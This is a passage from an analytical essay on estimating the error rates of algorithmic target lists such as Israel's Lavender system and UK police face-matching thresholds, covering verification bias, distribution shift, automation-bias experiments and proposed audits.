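Researchers can add dependence between the sources' errors to the model, but this adds unknowns. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, note that the data may then no longer give a unique answer. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) cites earlier work showing that models with different assumptions about shared errors can fit the same data equally well but give different accuracy estimates. The analyst then cannot tell from the data which model is right, and has to know how the sources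 work to choose between them.

These models are still useful. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence still gave much better results than treating an imperfect test as the truth. A small amount of ground truth also helps a great deal. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) simulated an AI that could barely tell two classes apart. Without true labels, the model overestimated one class's share by 21 percentage points. Supplying true labels for 10 percent of the items nearly eliminated this bias.

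### People whom nobody checks

Courts and armies can often learn the truth about a person only if they treated that person in a certain way. Ben-Michael and colleagues discuss this "selective labels" problem in the bail system. If a judge requires cash bail, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released without it. An army that kills a man likewise loses most of its chances to find out who he was, and it may never investigate the people it left alone.

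Records of the dead can be wrong. In 2025 +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* described a battalion in Rafah that killed about 100 Palestinians and recorded them all as terrorists. An officer in the battalion testified that all but two had been unarmed. An intelligence source who had accompanied troops said people "are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". These cases involved ground troops and not Lavender, but if an army recorded deaths from air strikes in the same way, it could not use those records to measure its software's error rate.

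Suppose 100 men on a list die in air strikes and 20 of them are civilians. The army counts each man as a fighter unless an inquiry finds otherwise. It investigates 10 of the deaths and identifies five civilians, so its records show an error rate of 5 percent instead of 20. If developers then train the software on those records, the training data will label the other 15 civilians as fighters.

Checking flagged names also does not show how many fighters the software missed. In the earlier example of a million people, threshold A flagged 10,980 people and missed 10,000 fighters. If staff checked 300 flagged and 1,000 unflagged people at random and made no mistakes, they could expect to find about 273 fighters in the first group and 10 in the second. Simply adding the results would suggest that the software had found 273 of 283 fighters, a miss rate of 4 percent, when the true rate is 50 percent.

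*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) explains a correction by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes, which scales the results from the people checked in each group up to the group's full size. Here it gives about 10,000 fighters among the flagged people and 9,900 among the rest, so the estimated miss rate is about 50 percent. The correction works only if officers chose whom to check using recorded information, such as the score. If the unflagged people they checked were mostly ones they already suspected for other reasons, they would overestimate the misses.

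The estimate would still be rough. Finding 10 fighters among 1,000 unflagged people is consistent with anything from about 5,000 to 18,000 missed fighters in the whole population. The estimate is also very sensitive to mistakes by the checkers. If they wrongly identified 1 percent of civilians as fighters, they would report about 20 fighters instead of 10, which would double the estimated number of misses. A commander could then lower the threshold to catch more fighters, even though about half of the reported misses were civilians.

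### Why a test result goes out of date

Even a perfect check measures the list's error rate only on the day staff drew the sample. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that during the war Palestinians changed phones all the time, lost them or gave them to friends. The magazine also reports that the displacement of almost the entire population made the army's databases and its programs for locating people's homes less reliable.

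Fleeing repeatedly can make civilians look more like militants. The 2021 book by the head of Unit 8200 lists frequent changes of address and a new phone every few months as features that could raise a person's rating. Families who flee repeatedly do both. Nobody has confirmed that Lavender gave these features much weight, but any system that weighted them heavily would have flagged more civilians as the war went on.

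If displacement raised threshold A's false positive rate from 0.1 to 0.2 percent in the example of a million people, the share of wrong names on the list would rise from 8.9 to 16 percent. Fighters who suspect how the software works can also stop using phones or behave more like civilians, so more of them escape detection.

Some changes do not appear in the data. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which the features stay exactly the same but the correct labels change. A man who leaves an armed group but keeps his phone and his friends would be such a case, because his score would stay the same although he is no longer a lawful target.

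Viveros Álvarez (2024) argues in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* that any advertised success rate could be deceptive because some systems keep learning from changing data. Even if an army froze the software during testing, it could not stop the population from changing.

### Estimating accuracy without new labels

Several recent methods try to detect such changes without checking anyone. Radar engineers need these methods because they often cannot find out quickly whether an echo came from a ship or a wave. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 71 radar recordings from the Chinese coast. They trained eight detectors, each on a single recording, and tested each on the other 70, which covered different sea conditions.

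Existing methods for estimating a detector's accuracy without ground truth, most of which rely on how confident the software is, were off by an average of 27 to 32 percentage points, with easy and difficult conditions weighted equally. Their errors were largest when the detector was making many mistakes, because it remained confident in its wrong answers. Two new methods by Zang and colleagues were off by 2 to 4 points.

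The new methods compare the detector's output with the share of targets in the training data. Suppose 20 percent of echoes in the training data came from targets, but the detector now labels 50 percent as targets. If the true share is still 20 percent, at least 30 percent of its answers must be wrong. This works for radar when sea conditions change but the number of ships does not. In a war the share of fighters changes too, so an army could not tell a real increase in fighters from an increase in mistakes.

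Other methods allow the share of targets to change but assume that something else stays constant. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) estimates a new base rate but, like Elkan's correction, assumes that the members of each class still look the same. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), most methods assume that the mix of features has changed but that people with the same features are as likely to be targets as before. Displacement and shared phones would violate both assumptions.

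A better algorithm alone cannot solve this problem. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows for one type of classifier that, if the data can change in any way, old labels and new unlabelled data lack the necessary information, which a fresh sample with correct labels provides. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many labels.

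Unlabelled data can still make estimates from a small labelled sample more precise. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) combines the two kinds of data to estimate true and false positive rates. An army could also use label-free methods to decide when to check more names. If those methods detected no change, it could not safely treat that as proof of accuracy, because civilians who newly resemble fighters could replace an equal number of fighters who now evade detection, leaving the list the same length.

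### What casualty records can and cannot show

Outsiders have the names of many of the dead but not the army's target lists. The most detailed figures on fighters killed in Gaza come from an Israeli military intelligence database, which +972 Magazine reported on with Local Call and The Guardian. In May 2025 it listed 47,653 people whom the army considered active in the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, with 7,330 marked as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead.

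Gaza's health ministry had recorded about 53,000 deaths by then, so the named fighters made up 17 percent. The journalists concluded that at least 83 percent of the dead were civilians. The army confirmed that the database exists. At first it did not dispute the figures, but three weeks later it called them incorrect without explaining why.

"At least" is too strong because, according to the intelligence sources, the database omits fighters whom the army could not identify by name and people who fought without belonging to either group. If the army had killed 20,000 fighters, as its chief of staff claimed in January 2025, civilians would have made up about 62 percent of the 53,000 dead. Intelligence sources dismissed a similar earlier estimate of 17,000, which was not based on a list of names. The health ministry may also have missed many deaths, and including them could raise the civilian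 share.

Even an exact civilian share of deaths would not be Lavender's error rate, because many people died in attacks that did not involve Lavender, and strikes on correctly identified fighters also killed civilians. The table shows three invented campaigns of 100 strikes each. Every strike kills the intended man and a fixed average number of civilian bystanders.

| Strikes aimed at the wrong man | Civilian bystanders per strike | Total deaths | Fighters killed | Civilian share |
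|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 600 | 100 | 83 percent |
| 10 | 4.4 | 540 | 90 | 83 percent |
| 50 | 2 | 300 | 50 | 83 percent |

The same civilian share of deaths can result from perfect identification or from software that is wrong half the time. To tell which was the case, investigators would need to know whom each strike was meant to kill, who actually died and what later evidence showed about the intended man. Post-strike assessments could provide this information, but only for people the army attacked.

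The database of 47,653 names is more useful than the death count for judging Lavender. If Lavender's peak list was 90 percent correct, the 33,300 militants on it would equal nearly all the fighters in pre-war estimates, but only 70 percent of the people in the database. The database therefore weakens the earlier argument that far more than 3,700 names must have been wrong. It is not conclusive, because it dates from 2025 and may include people who joined the groups during the war.

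According to the sources, the army compiled the list from the groups' own documents, which the journalists could not verify. If the army seized those documents after Lavender had produced its early lists, it could compare the two. The documents would be a largely independent check, though they might include former members and leave out secret ones. The army could make this comparison without questioning anyone or revealing an informant, and could publish only the number of matches.

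### An audit that an army could carry out

The IDF says that an analyst must identify every target independently of its tools. Analysts who can do this before each strike can also do it for a few hundred people in an audit, and if they cannot, the IDF lacks the verification it says it requires. The audit would be worthwhile without perfect ground truth, but the IDF would first have to write down a stricter test for whether a name is correct than "affiliation with Hamas".

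Auditors could start with 300 flagged people and mix in 200 whom the software did not flag. They could add 100 people whose status the army knows from strong evidence, half of them fighters and half civilians who resemble fighters in the data. The results for these 100 would show how often the checkers are wrong. The checkers should not know which group a person came from or see any score, and they should rely on evidence the software did not use. Two teams could judge each file separately.

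Half of the 300 flagged people in the audit should come from just above the threshold. Suppose a list has 10,000 names. Of the 1,000 nearest the threshold, 55 percent are wrong, compared with 5 percent of the other 9,000, so the overall error rate is 10 percent. A simple random sample of 300 would include about 30 of the people nearest the threshold, and the interval for their error rate would run from about 38 to 71 percent. With 150 from each group, it would run from 47 to 63 percent. The estimate for the whole list would be about as precise as with the simple random sample if auditors weight each group by its size. If most of the 200 unflagged people came from just below the threshold, the audit would also show what a commander would gain or lose by lowering the threshold.

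Checkers will be unable to classify some people. If they confirm 240 of 300 names, reject 20 and cannot decide on 40, the error rate before any correction is between 7 and 20 percent. The legal presumption of civilian status supports using the higher figure when deciding whether the list meets the army's error tolerance.

The army should set its error tolerance before it sees the audit's result. It should repeat the audit at fixed intervals, and without waiting for the next scheduled one after a mass displacement or any change to the threshold, the target definition, the training data or the model.

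The same audit should cover people whom officers nominated without the software. Adding 300 of their names would bring the total to 900 files. Two separate checks of each file, at three hours per check, would take 5,400 hours. A hundred analysts working in continuous shifts could finish in a little over two days.

Comparing software with officers is easier than measuring the true error rate of either. If the checkers are equally accurate on both sets of names, the difference between the shares they confirm equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With the earlier figures of 98 and 50 percent, a true difference of 10 points would appear as about 5, which is too small but still shows which method is more accurate. The comparison fails if the checkers share more evidence with one method than with the other, because they would then overlook more of that method's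 mistakes.

The army could also measure what the software adds to an officer's judgement by randomly choosing which analysts see its recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues used this design with a judge in Wisconsin and proved that it can measure the difference between the error rates with and without the recommendation, even when neither rate can be known. An army could run the comparison on old files, without attacking anyone, to get evidence on whether B. was right to trust a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier.

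## Experiments: whether human review corrects a threshold set too low

Whether a threshold largely decides whom an army attacks depends on how many wrong flags human reviewers catch. Experiments can measure this because the experimenters know the right answer to every case. Nobody has published an experiment on the review of a real target list, but several studies have measured how people respond when software gives them wrong answers about aircraft, faces or mammograms.

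### How many mistakes a reviewer has to catch

In the earlier example of a million people, the lower threshold, B, put 25,800 names on the list, 9,800 of them wrong. Suppose reviewers catch 20 percent of the wrong names and mistakenly reject 5 percent of the fighters on the list. They then approve 7,840 wrong names and 15,200 right ones, so 34 percent of the approved list is wrong, compared with 38 percent before review. The table shows the results for other detection rates, assuming reviewers still reject 5 percent of the fighters.

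| Share of wrong flags caught | Wrong names approved | Share of the approved list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 7,840 | 34 percent |
| 50 percent | 4,900 | 24 percent |
| 80 percent | 1,960 | 11 percent |
| 85 percent | 1,470 | 8.8 percent |
| 90 percent | 980 | 6.1 percent |

The threshold still matters when review is good. The stricter threshold, A, gave a list that was 8.9 percent wrong before any review. Reviewers would have to catch about 85 percent of the wrong flags on list B to bring it down to that level. They would still approve about 1,500 wrong names, about 50 percent more than the unreviewed list A contained, because list B is longer. If equally good reviewers checked list A, only about 1.5 percent of the names they approved would be wrong.

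Reviewers improve a list only if they approve fighters more often than they approve other people. To bring list B's error rate down to 8.9 percent, they have to approve fighters about six times as often. Rejecting a fifth of the names at random would leave the error rate at 38 percent, so a high rejection rate does not prove that reviewers are catching mistakes.

Some Israeli officers described checking only that a target was male. If all 9,800 people wrongly flagged are men, this check catches none of the errors. If a tenth are women, it removes 980 names, and 36 percent of the names left on the list are still wrong.

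A more demanding check can do much better. Suppose analysts approve a man only if they overhear him discussing his role in the armed group, and 60 percent of fighters and 5 percent of other people pass this test. The analysts would approve 9,600 fighters and 490 other people from list B, so 4.9 percent of the approved names would be wrong. The approved names would include nearly as many fighters as list A and half as many mistakes. An army could defend a low threshold if it had time to check all 25,800 names this strictly and did so.

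### Wrong advice about aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which the experimenters made right or wrong at random. Respondents could then change their answer, and did so 23 percent of the time.

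This figure combines right and wrong advice and includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the respondent and gave no reason to switch, so it does not measure how often respondents detected wrong advice. Respondents averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses little by following an adviser.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured the effect of wrong AI advice using only the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the aircraft against a guide. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, they estimated that cadets switched to the AI's wrong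 answer 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the survey group.

These rates probably understate how often people gave up a right answer. The number of trials is about what it would be if the analysis included everyone who received AI advice in the easier rounds, even people whose first answer already matched it. People who had already made the same mistake as the AI could not switch to it, so including them lowers the rate. If the cadets' first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as they were during practice, they gave up about 11 percent of their right answers.

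On the same assumption, cadets ended with the right answer in about 69 percent of the rounds with wrong advice. Reviewers who caught errors at that rate would fall well short of the 85 percent needed for list B, mostly because of their own misjudgements. An army that trained its analysts to resist the software would still have to make sure they could judge the evidence themselves.

Kahn and colleagues think training may explain why the cadets did better than the public, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI and took the survey three years later than the public did. They were also volunteers, and fewer than half of those invited took part.

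### Wrong advice with nothing left to check

People deferred to the machine far more often in a simulation by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each for about two-thirds of a second and each with a symbol showing whether the place contained enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own opinion, which was random, and participants answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

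| | In person, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3 percent | 67.3 percent |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1 percent | 65.0 percent |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8 percent | 41.3 percent |

The online group ended up less accurate than chance, even though the robot was introduced with a warning that it could be wrong. Participants were somewhat less likely to reverse an answer if it had been right, or if they had first identified the people as civilians. The second tendency suggests some reluctance to kill, even in a game.

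The participants who deferred to the robot had been only about 50 percent confident in their first answers. They could not look at the symbol again or find out during the task whether they or the robot had been right. Holbrook and colleagues stress that they did not model the task on real military procedures, but an analyst who has only the telephone records that the software scored may be in a similar position. The cadets could compare an aircraft with a guide, which probably helps explain why they deferred so much less often, though the two tasks also differed in other ways.

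In both experiments, people formed their own view before they received advice. An analyst who reviews a nomination sees the software's answer first, so they may have no earlier judgement to defend.

### What reviewers hear about the system's accuracy

Horowitz and Kahn described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still being tested. Describing an AI adviser as extensively tested made people switch about 1.7 percentage points more often. It made almost no difference among the younger, university-educated people whom Kahn and colleagues selected from that survey.

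The cadets were more responsive to how the adviser was described. With AI and human advisers combined, they switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 percent when it had not. The ratio is more reliable than the two rates, because elsewhere the paper puts the cadets' overall switching rate at 14 percent. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was correct, so the "tested" adviser's advice was no better. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but that would be right only if the description were informative.

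Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, measured how accuracy labels affect mistakes. They asked 94 people, mostly students in Germany, whether pairs of photographs showed the same man, and showed them a face-matching program's answers. The program was right about 93 percent of the time, but participants read that it was 95 percent accurate, 70 percent accurate or of unknown accuracy.

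In the fitted model, when the program was wrong, a typical participant gave the right answer about 73 percent of the time after reading that it was 95 percent accurate. The figure was 79 percent with the lower stated accuracy and 80 percent with none. A high stated accuracy therefore made people worse at catching the program's errors, which is the purpose of human review. When the program was right, the stated accuracy made little difference.

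Experience of a reliable system can have a similar effect. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants received feedback on their own performance and first worked with software that made no mistakes. They then relied on it more and made more errors when it began to give wrong answers. If Israeli analysts heard that Lavender had passed its sample check with 90 percent accuracy, they may have caught fewer of the remaining mistakes.

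Senior officers can weaken review more directly by instructing staff, in standing procedures, to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues point out that the fault then lies with the organisation, not with the operator's psychology. Measuring how easily individual analysts defer to machines would then miss the main cause.

### Rare mistakes

Reviewers also miss more mistakes when mistakes are uncommon, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In an experiment by Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger, people compared pairs of photographs to detect false identities. They missed about 25 percent of the mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50 percent when only a tenth were (summarised in Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024, *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*). Other researchers have found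 the effect among professionals.

*You shall not pass*, a study of how people detect fake identity documents, found that people made more errors on whichever kind of pair, matching or mismatched, was rarer, even when the rarer kind made up 20 percent of pairs. It estimates that fewer than 1 percent of real travellers carry false documents, so laboratory studies probably understate how often officials miss them.

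For target lists, the effect partly offsets a low threshold. Reviewers of list B would see mistakes more often than reviewers of list A and might catch a larger share of them. If they caught 50 percent on list A and 75 percent on list B, and rejected 5 percent of the fighters on both, 4.9 percent of the approved names from list A and 14 percent of those from list B would be wrong. The gap would be narrower than before review, but list B would still have almost three times the error rate of list A.

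The same effect makes human review less useful as software improves. If a list is already 99 percent correct, analysts would go through about 100 names for each mistake. They would probably miss a larger share of the mistakes than on a less accurate list, though fewer wrong names would get through in total.

*Understanding face matching* reports that long sessions, time pressure and lack of sleep make people worse at noticing that two faces differ. During long sessions, their accuracy on pairs that do match stays largely stable. If the same holds in targeting, analysts tired by a long session would approve real fighters about as often as before but mistakenly approve more civilians as targets.

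The evidence on time pressure is less consistent. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) found that people relied more on software when they had less time, but did not accept more of its errors. Their accuracy fell when the software was wrong, however much time they had. It is therefore too early to treat B.'s 20 seconds per target as proof of a particular detection rate. But a short limit does prevent an analyst from looking for new evidence, which none of these face-matching tasks required participants to do.

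### What trained reviewers have achieved

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for medical staff, describes an experiment with people who read mammograms. Software suggested how suspicious each image was, and the experimenters made some of the suggestions wrong. Readers were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers, 24.8 percent among moderately experienced ones and 45.5 percent among the most experienced.

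If these figures applied to target reviewers who rejected 5 percent of the fighters, 34 percent of the names left on list B would still be wrong after review by the least experienced group, and 26 percent after review by the most experienced. The comparison is loose because the mammogram readers chose among several grades of suspicion, while target reviewers accept or reject a name.

Security inspectors did much better in *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* (2025), which compared their decisions with those of contraband-detection software. The software flagged 13,240 images, and an expert later judged that 4,952 of the flags, or 37 percent, were wrong, almost the same share as on list B. The inspectors had correctly cleared 4,473 of these, or 90 percent, but had also wrongly cleared 840 of the 8,288 images that did show contraband.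 Only 6 percent of the flags they upheld were wrong.

This is the best evidence here that people can correct a poor list, though it comes from trained staff judging images that contain the answer. If the inspectors decided without seeing the software's output, however, the result measures a second independent opinion, not the review of a nomination. The IDF's stated procedure, in which an analyst must make the identification, would be closer to this than a quick look at a name on a list. But an analyst studying telephone records has a harder task, because no record shows membership of an armed group as plainly as an image can show a knife.

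### When people distrust the machine

Other experiments show that people don't always defer to software, even when it is right. In their own tests, Mueller and colleagues told 110 Londoners that a face-recognition system was over 99.9 percent accurate, and it made no mistakes on the 160 pairs in the test. The participants still overruled it, and none of them got every pair right. Their estimates of their own accuracy were also only weakly related to their actual accuracy, so an army can't learn its analysts' detection rate by asking them.

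*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) describes a similar pattern in five earlier experiments with software that was more than 90 percent accurate. People did better with the software than alone, but worse than the software by itself, because they overturned some of its correct decisions and missed some of its errors.

An army may still have reason to keep reviewers whose judgement is worse than the software's, because reviewers who distrust the software can reduce the risk to civilians. Suppose reviewers of list A catch half the wrong flags but also reject 10 percent of the fighters. They correct 490 mistakes and make 1,000 new ones, so overall accuracy falls. But the new mistakes take fighters off the list, and the share of wrong names falls from 8.9 to 5.2 percent.

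Civilians can also die when people distrust software that is correct. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Their experiment is weaker evidence of distrust than it appears. They report that cadets and members of the public each rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure also seems to include people who were already right and kept their answer when the AI agreed with them.

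People may also trust software on facts but not on morals. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of military ethical decisions, participants who received advice from a robot often questioned its moral authority, and none described following it blindly. Their accounts of their reasons may not match what influenced them. Moreover, the names on a target list appear as factual findings about who people are. An officer who would never let a computer decide whether killing someone is right might still accept its answer about whether that person is a fighter.

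### What nobody has tested

All these experiments differ from targeting in ways that could raise or lower the detection rate. Nobody died if a participant was wrong, and real stakes might make analysts more careful, but fear of letting a fighter escape might make them approve more names. The advice about aircraft and drone targets was also wrong about half the time, far more often than an army would expect from a system it had adopted.

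*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of more than 2,000 real incidents of civilian casualties. The analysis attributed the vast majority to human error, such as mistaking civilians for combatants, although the militaries concerned had conducted legal and policy reviews of every strike. The paper concludes that AI could help catch human mistakes. The incidents show that human review often fails even without a classifier, but they cannot be used to calculate how often reviewers catch wrong targets, because they include only the mistakes that got through and not the wrong targets that reviewers rejected.

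No public experiment has changed the threshold of a real targeting system and measured what its reviewers then approved. An army could add such a test to the audit suggested earlier. It could give analysts two sets of files, one with 10 percent of the names wrong and the other with 40 percent wrong, without telling them which is which, and count the mistakes they catch in each.

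## Audits of civilian systems: thresholds for police face matching, detention and child protection

No army has published what happened when it changed the threshold of a targeting system. British police changed the threshold of a face-matching system in 2024, and some of the resulting figures became public. Civilian authorities also use scores to help decide whom to hold before trial and which families to investigate. Mistakes in these civilian systems rarely kill anyone, and courts, journalists and inspectors can see more of how they work than they can with military systems. The civilian cases offer some evidence of why organisations change their thresholds and whether outsiders can make them reverse those changes.

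### A stricter threshold that lasted a few weeks

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, such as one from a security camera or phone, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Software from the company Cognitec scores how closely each photograph resembles the picture. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on this software, police run around 25,000 searches a month.

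In September 2024, police chiefs learned from tests by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, that their facial recognition software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the threshold enough to reduce the bias significantly. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained about getting fewer "investigative leads", and the council reversed its decision the following month.

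Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* summarises a November 2026 report by inspectors who reviewed the episode. In this account, the council told chief constables about the stricter setting in November 2024 and lowered the threshold again later that month. Both versions would be right if the council raised the threshold in October and announced it in November. Either way, the stricter setting probably lasted only weeks.

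The council both raised and lowered the threshold, apparently without any outside check. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), could not have objected because it did not know about the bias. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner said the office had learned of the problem only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, criticised the police for using the technology without adequate safeguards.

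### What each step of the threshold costs

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the software's error rates at five thresholds. The testers ran 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was in a database of about 180,000 pictures, and 3,914 for people whose photograph was not, so any match in the second group was false. The last column below is calculated from these results and assumes equal numbers of both kinds of search.

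| Threshold | Searches that found the right person | Searches that returned only false matches | False matches added per right match gained, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 percent | 0.0 percent | |
| 0.85 | 97.4 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.04 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 percent | 2.7 percent | 1.6 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 percent | 13.1 percent | 21 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 percent | 32.6 percent | 65 |

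Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 does almost no harm, but lowering it from 0.80 to 0.75 makes sense only if a missed suspect is about 21 times as bad as a false match. Police could defend that ratio only if false matches rarely led to arrests.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use, but the Home Office says that at the operational setting the software returned the true match in over 99 percent of searches. In the published test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. The police therefore probably use a threshold so low that lowering it further would add mostly false leads.

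Real searches are likely to produce more errors than the test did. Most of the test photographs were good quality, unlike many security camera images. The police database is also about 100 times as large as the one in the test, so a search is more likely to return a wrong match at the same threshold.

Error rates also differed widely by race. At 0.80, searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a false match 9.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for white women. Wilding and Boffey's figure of "almost 100 times" matches these results. The difference is real, but the ratio is imprecise because the figure for white women probably represents about one false match.

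Ratios like this can mislead someone who is choosing a threshold, because lowering the threshold can reduce the ratio while increasing false matches in both groups. At a threshold of 0.70, the false match rate was 71.6 percent for Black women and 14.9 percent for white women. The ratio was about five, down from about 100 at the higher threshold, but the gap had grown from about 10 percentage points to 57.

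A single threshold also creates a different trade-off for each group. Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 adds about six false matches for every correct one when police search for Black women, but about 18 correct matches for every false one when they search for white women.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated false matches in the test but widened the gap in misses between ethnic groups. The software then failed to find 17 percent of the Black men whose photographs were in the database, compared with 1 percent of the Asian men. The higher threshold does less harm to innocent people, but it makes the police's chance of identifying a suspect depend more on his ethnicity.

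The laboratory also estimated who would appear as the top false match if the people searched for had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as the people police arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up about 1 percent of the people searched for and 9 percent of the false matches. White men would make up 69 percent of the people searched for and 29 percent of the false matches.

### How many of the lost leads were real

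Some of the leads the police complained of losing must have been false. Suppose that only 15 of every 100 searches were for someone in the database. With the accuracy measured at 0.90, about 14 searches would return a match, nearly all of them right. The police reported the same share of matches under the stricter threshold. Under the old threshold, 56 of every 100 searches returned a match, so at least 41 would have returned only the wrong people. The stricter threshold would then have removed about 41 false leads for every right one lost.

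The same published figures also fit a case that favours the police. Suppose that 50 of every 100 searches were for someone in the database, and that the old threshold found all 50 along with six false matches. Poor camera images lower the scores of true matches, so the stricter threshold might have kept only 14 of the 50. The police would then have lost 36 correct leads to avoid six false ones.

To tell these cases apart, the police would have had to record which matches were correct. According to Biometric Update, inspectors found that forces often lacked the information to evaluate how much the searches contributed to investigations and could not clearly show that the searches improved performance. The drop from 56 to 14 percent does not establish that the stricter threshold did more harm than good, though the council may have been right that it did.

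Police may also depend less on the software than the complaint suggests. The New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) reports figures that Mike Neville, a former London detective, obtained from his old force. In the year to March 2025, the force identified 10,431 people from pictures of unknown suspects. Software made 2,126 of those identifications, and people made the rest.

### Whether officers made up for the lower threshold

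The Home Office defends the system much as the IDF defends Lavender. It says that matches are only leads, that a trained operator and then an investigating officer must examine them, and that officers must find other evidence before they act.

In a Home Office survey of 779 database users, nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. Biometric Update also reports that about a third of officers did not know that a match falls short of the legal requirement for evidence of identification. Only 13 percent of eligible users responded, so the shares among all users could differ.

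The inspectorate, HMICFRS, found that experienced investigators generally understood the need to check a facial recognition match, but less experienced ones often did not. Inspectors also found a few cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. In its press release, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, HMICFRS called for more to be done to reduce the risk of wrongful arrests.

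In one known mistake, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old man from Southampton, at home after face-matching software linked him to footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he said he had never visited. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, says police held him for nine hours. The distance gave officers an obvious reason to look for more evidence before arresting him. The reports do not give his match score or the threshold, so a higher threshold might not have prevented the arrest.

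According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because many forces did not audit 1 percent of their search records, as required. LBC reports that of 43 forces, two audited the required number, 10 audited more, and 22 sent no return or an incomplete one. Seven had not appointed an auditor, and auditors at the other two could not access the database.

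Publicity led to changes. When the Home Office published the test results in December 2025, it announced that it had bought a new algorithm and asked for the inspection. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that in November 2026 the government proposed a new law, compulsory evidence from independent bias tests, and a regulator with the power to pause deployments. But the new algorithm was not due until 2027, and Big Brother Watch said that police were still using the old one at biased settings. There is no public sign that the council restored the stricter threshold.

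### Live cameras in London, Wales and Essex

Police also use cameras that scan passers-by and compare their faces with a watchlist. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested the NEC software that London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use for this. Computer Weekly reports that at a threshold of 0.6 the testers found no statistically significant difference between demographic groups. They estimated that the software would falsely match one passer-by in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 people, and one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. At the same threshold, a watchlist ten times as long therefore produces about ten times as many false alerts.

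Each UK police force chooses its own face-matching threshold. According to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, the Metropolitan Police raised its minimum threshold from 0.6 to 0.64 in July 2024. South Wales Police also uses 0.64 and allows officers to lower it only if they give a full rationale. Essex Police, which used different software, set its threshold at 55. Scores from different programs are not comparable, so these numbers do not show which force was strictest.

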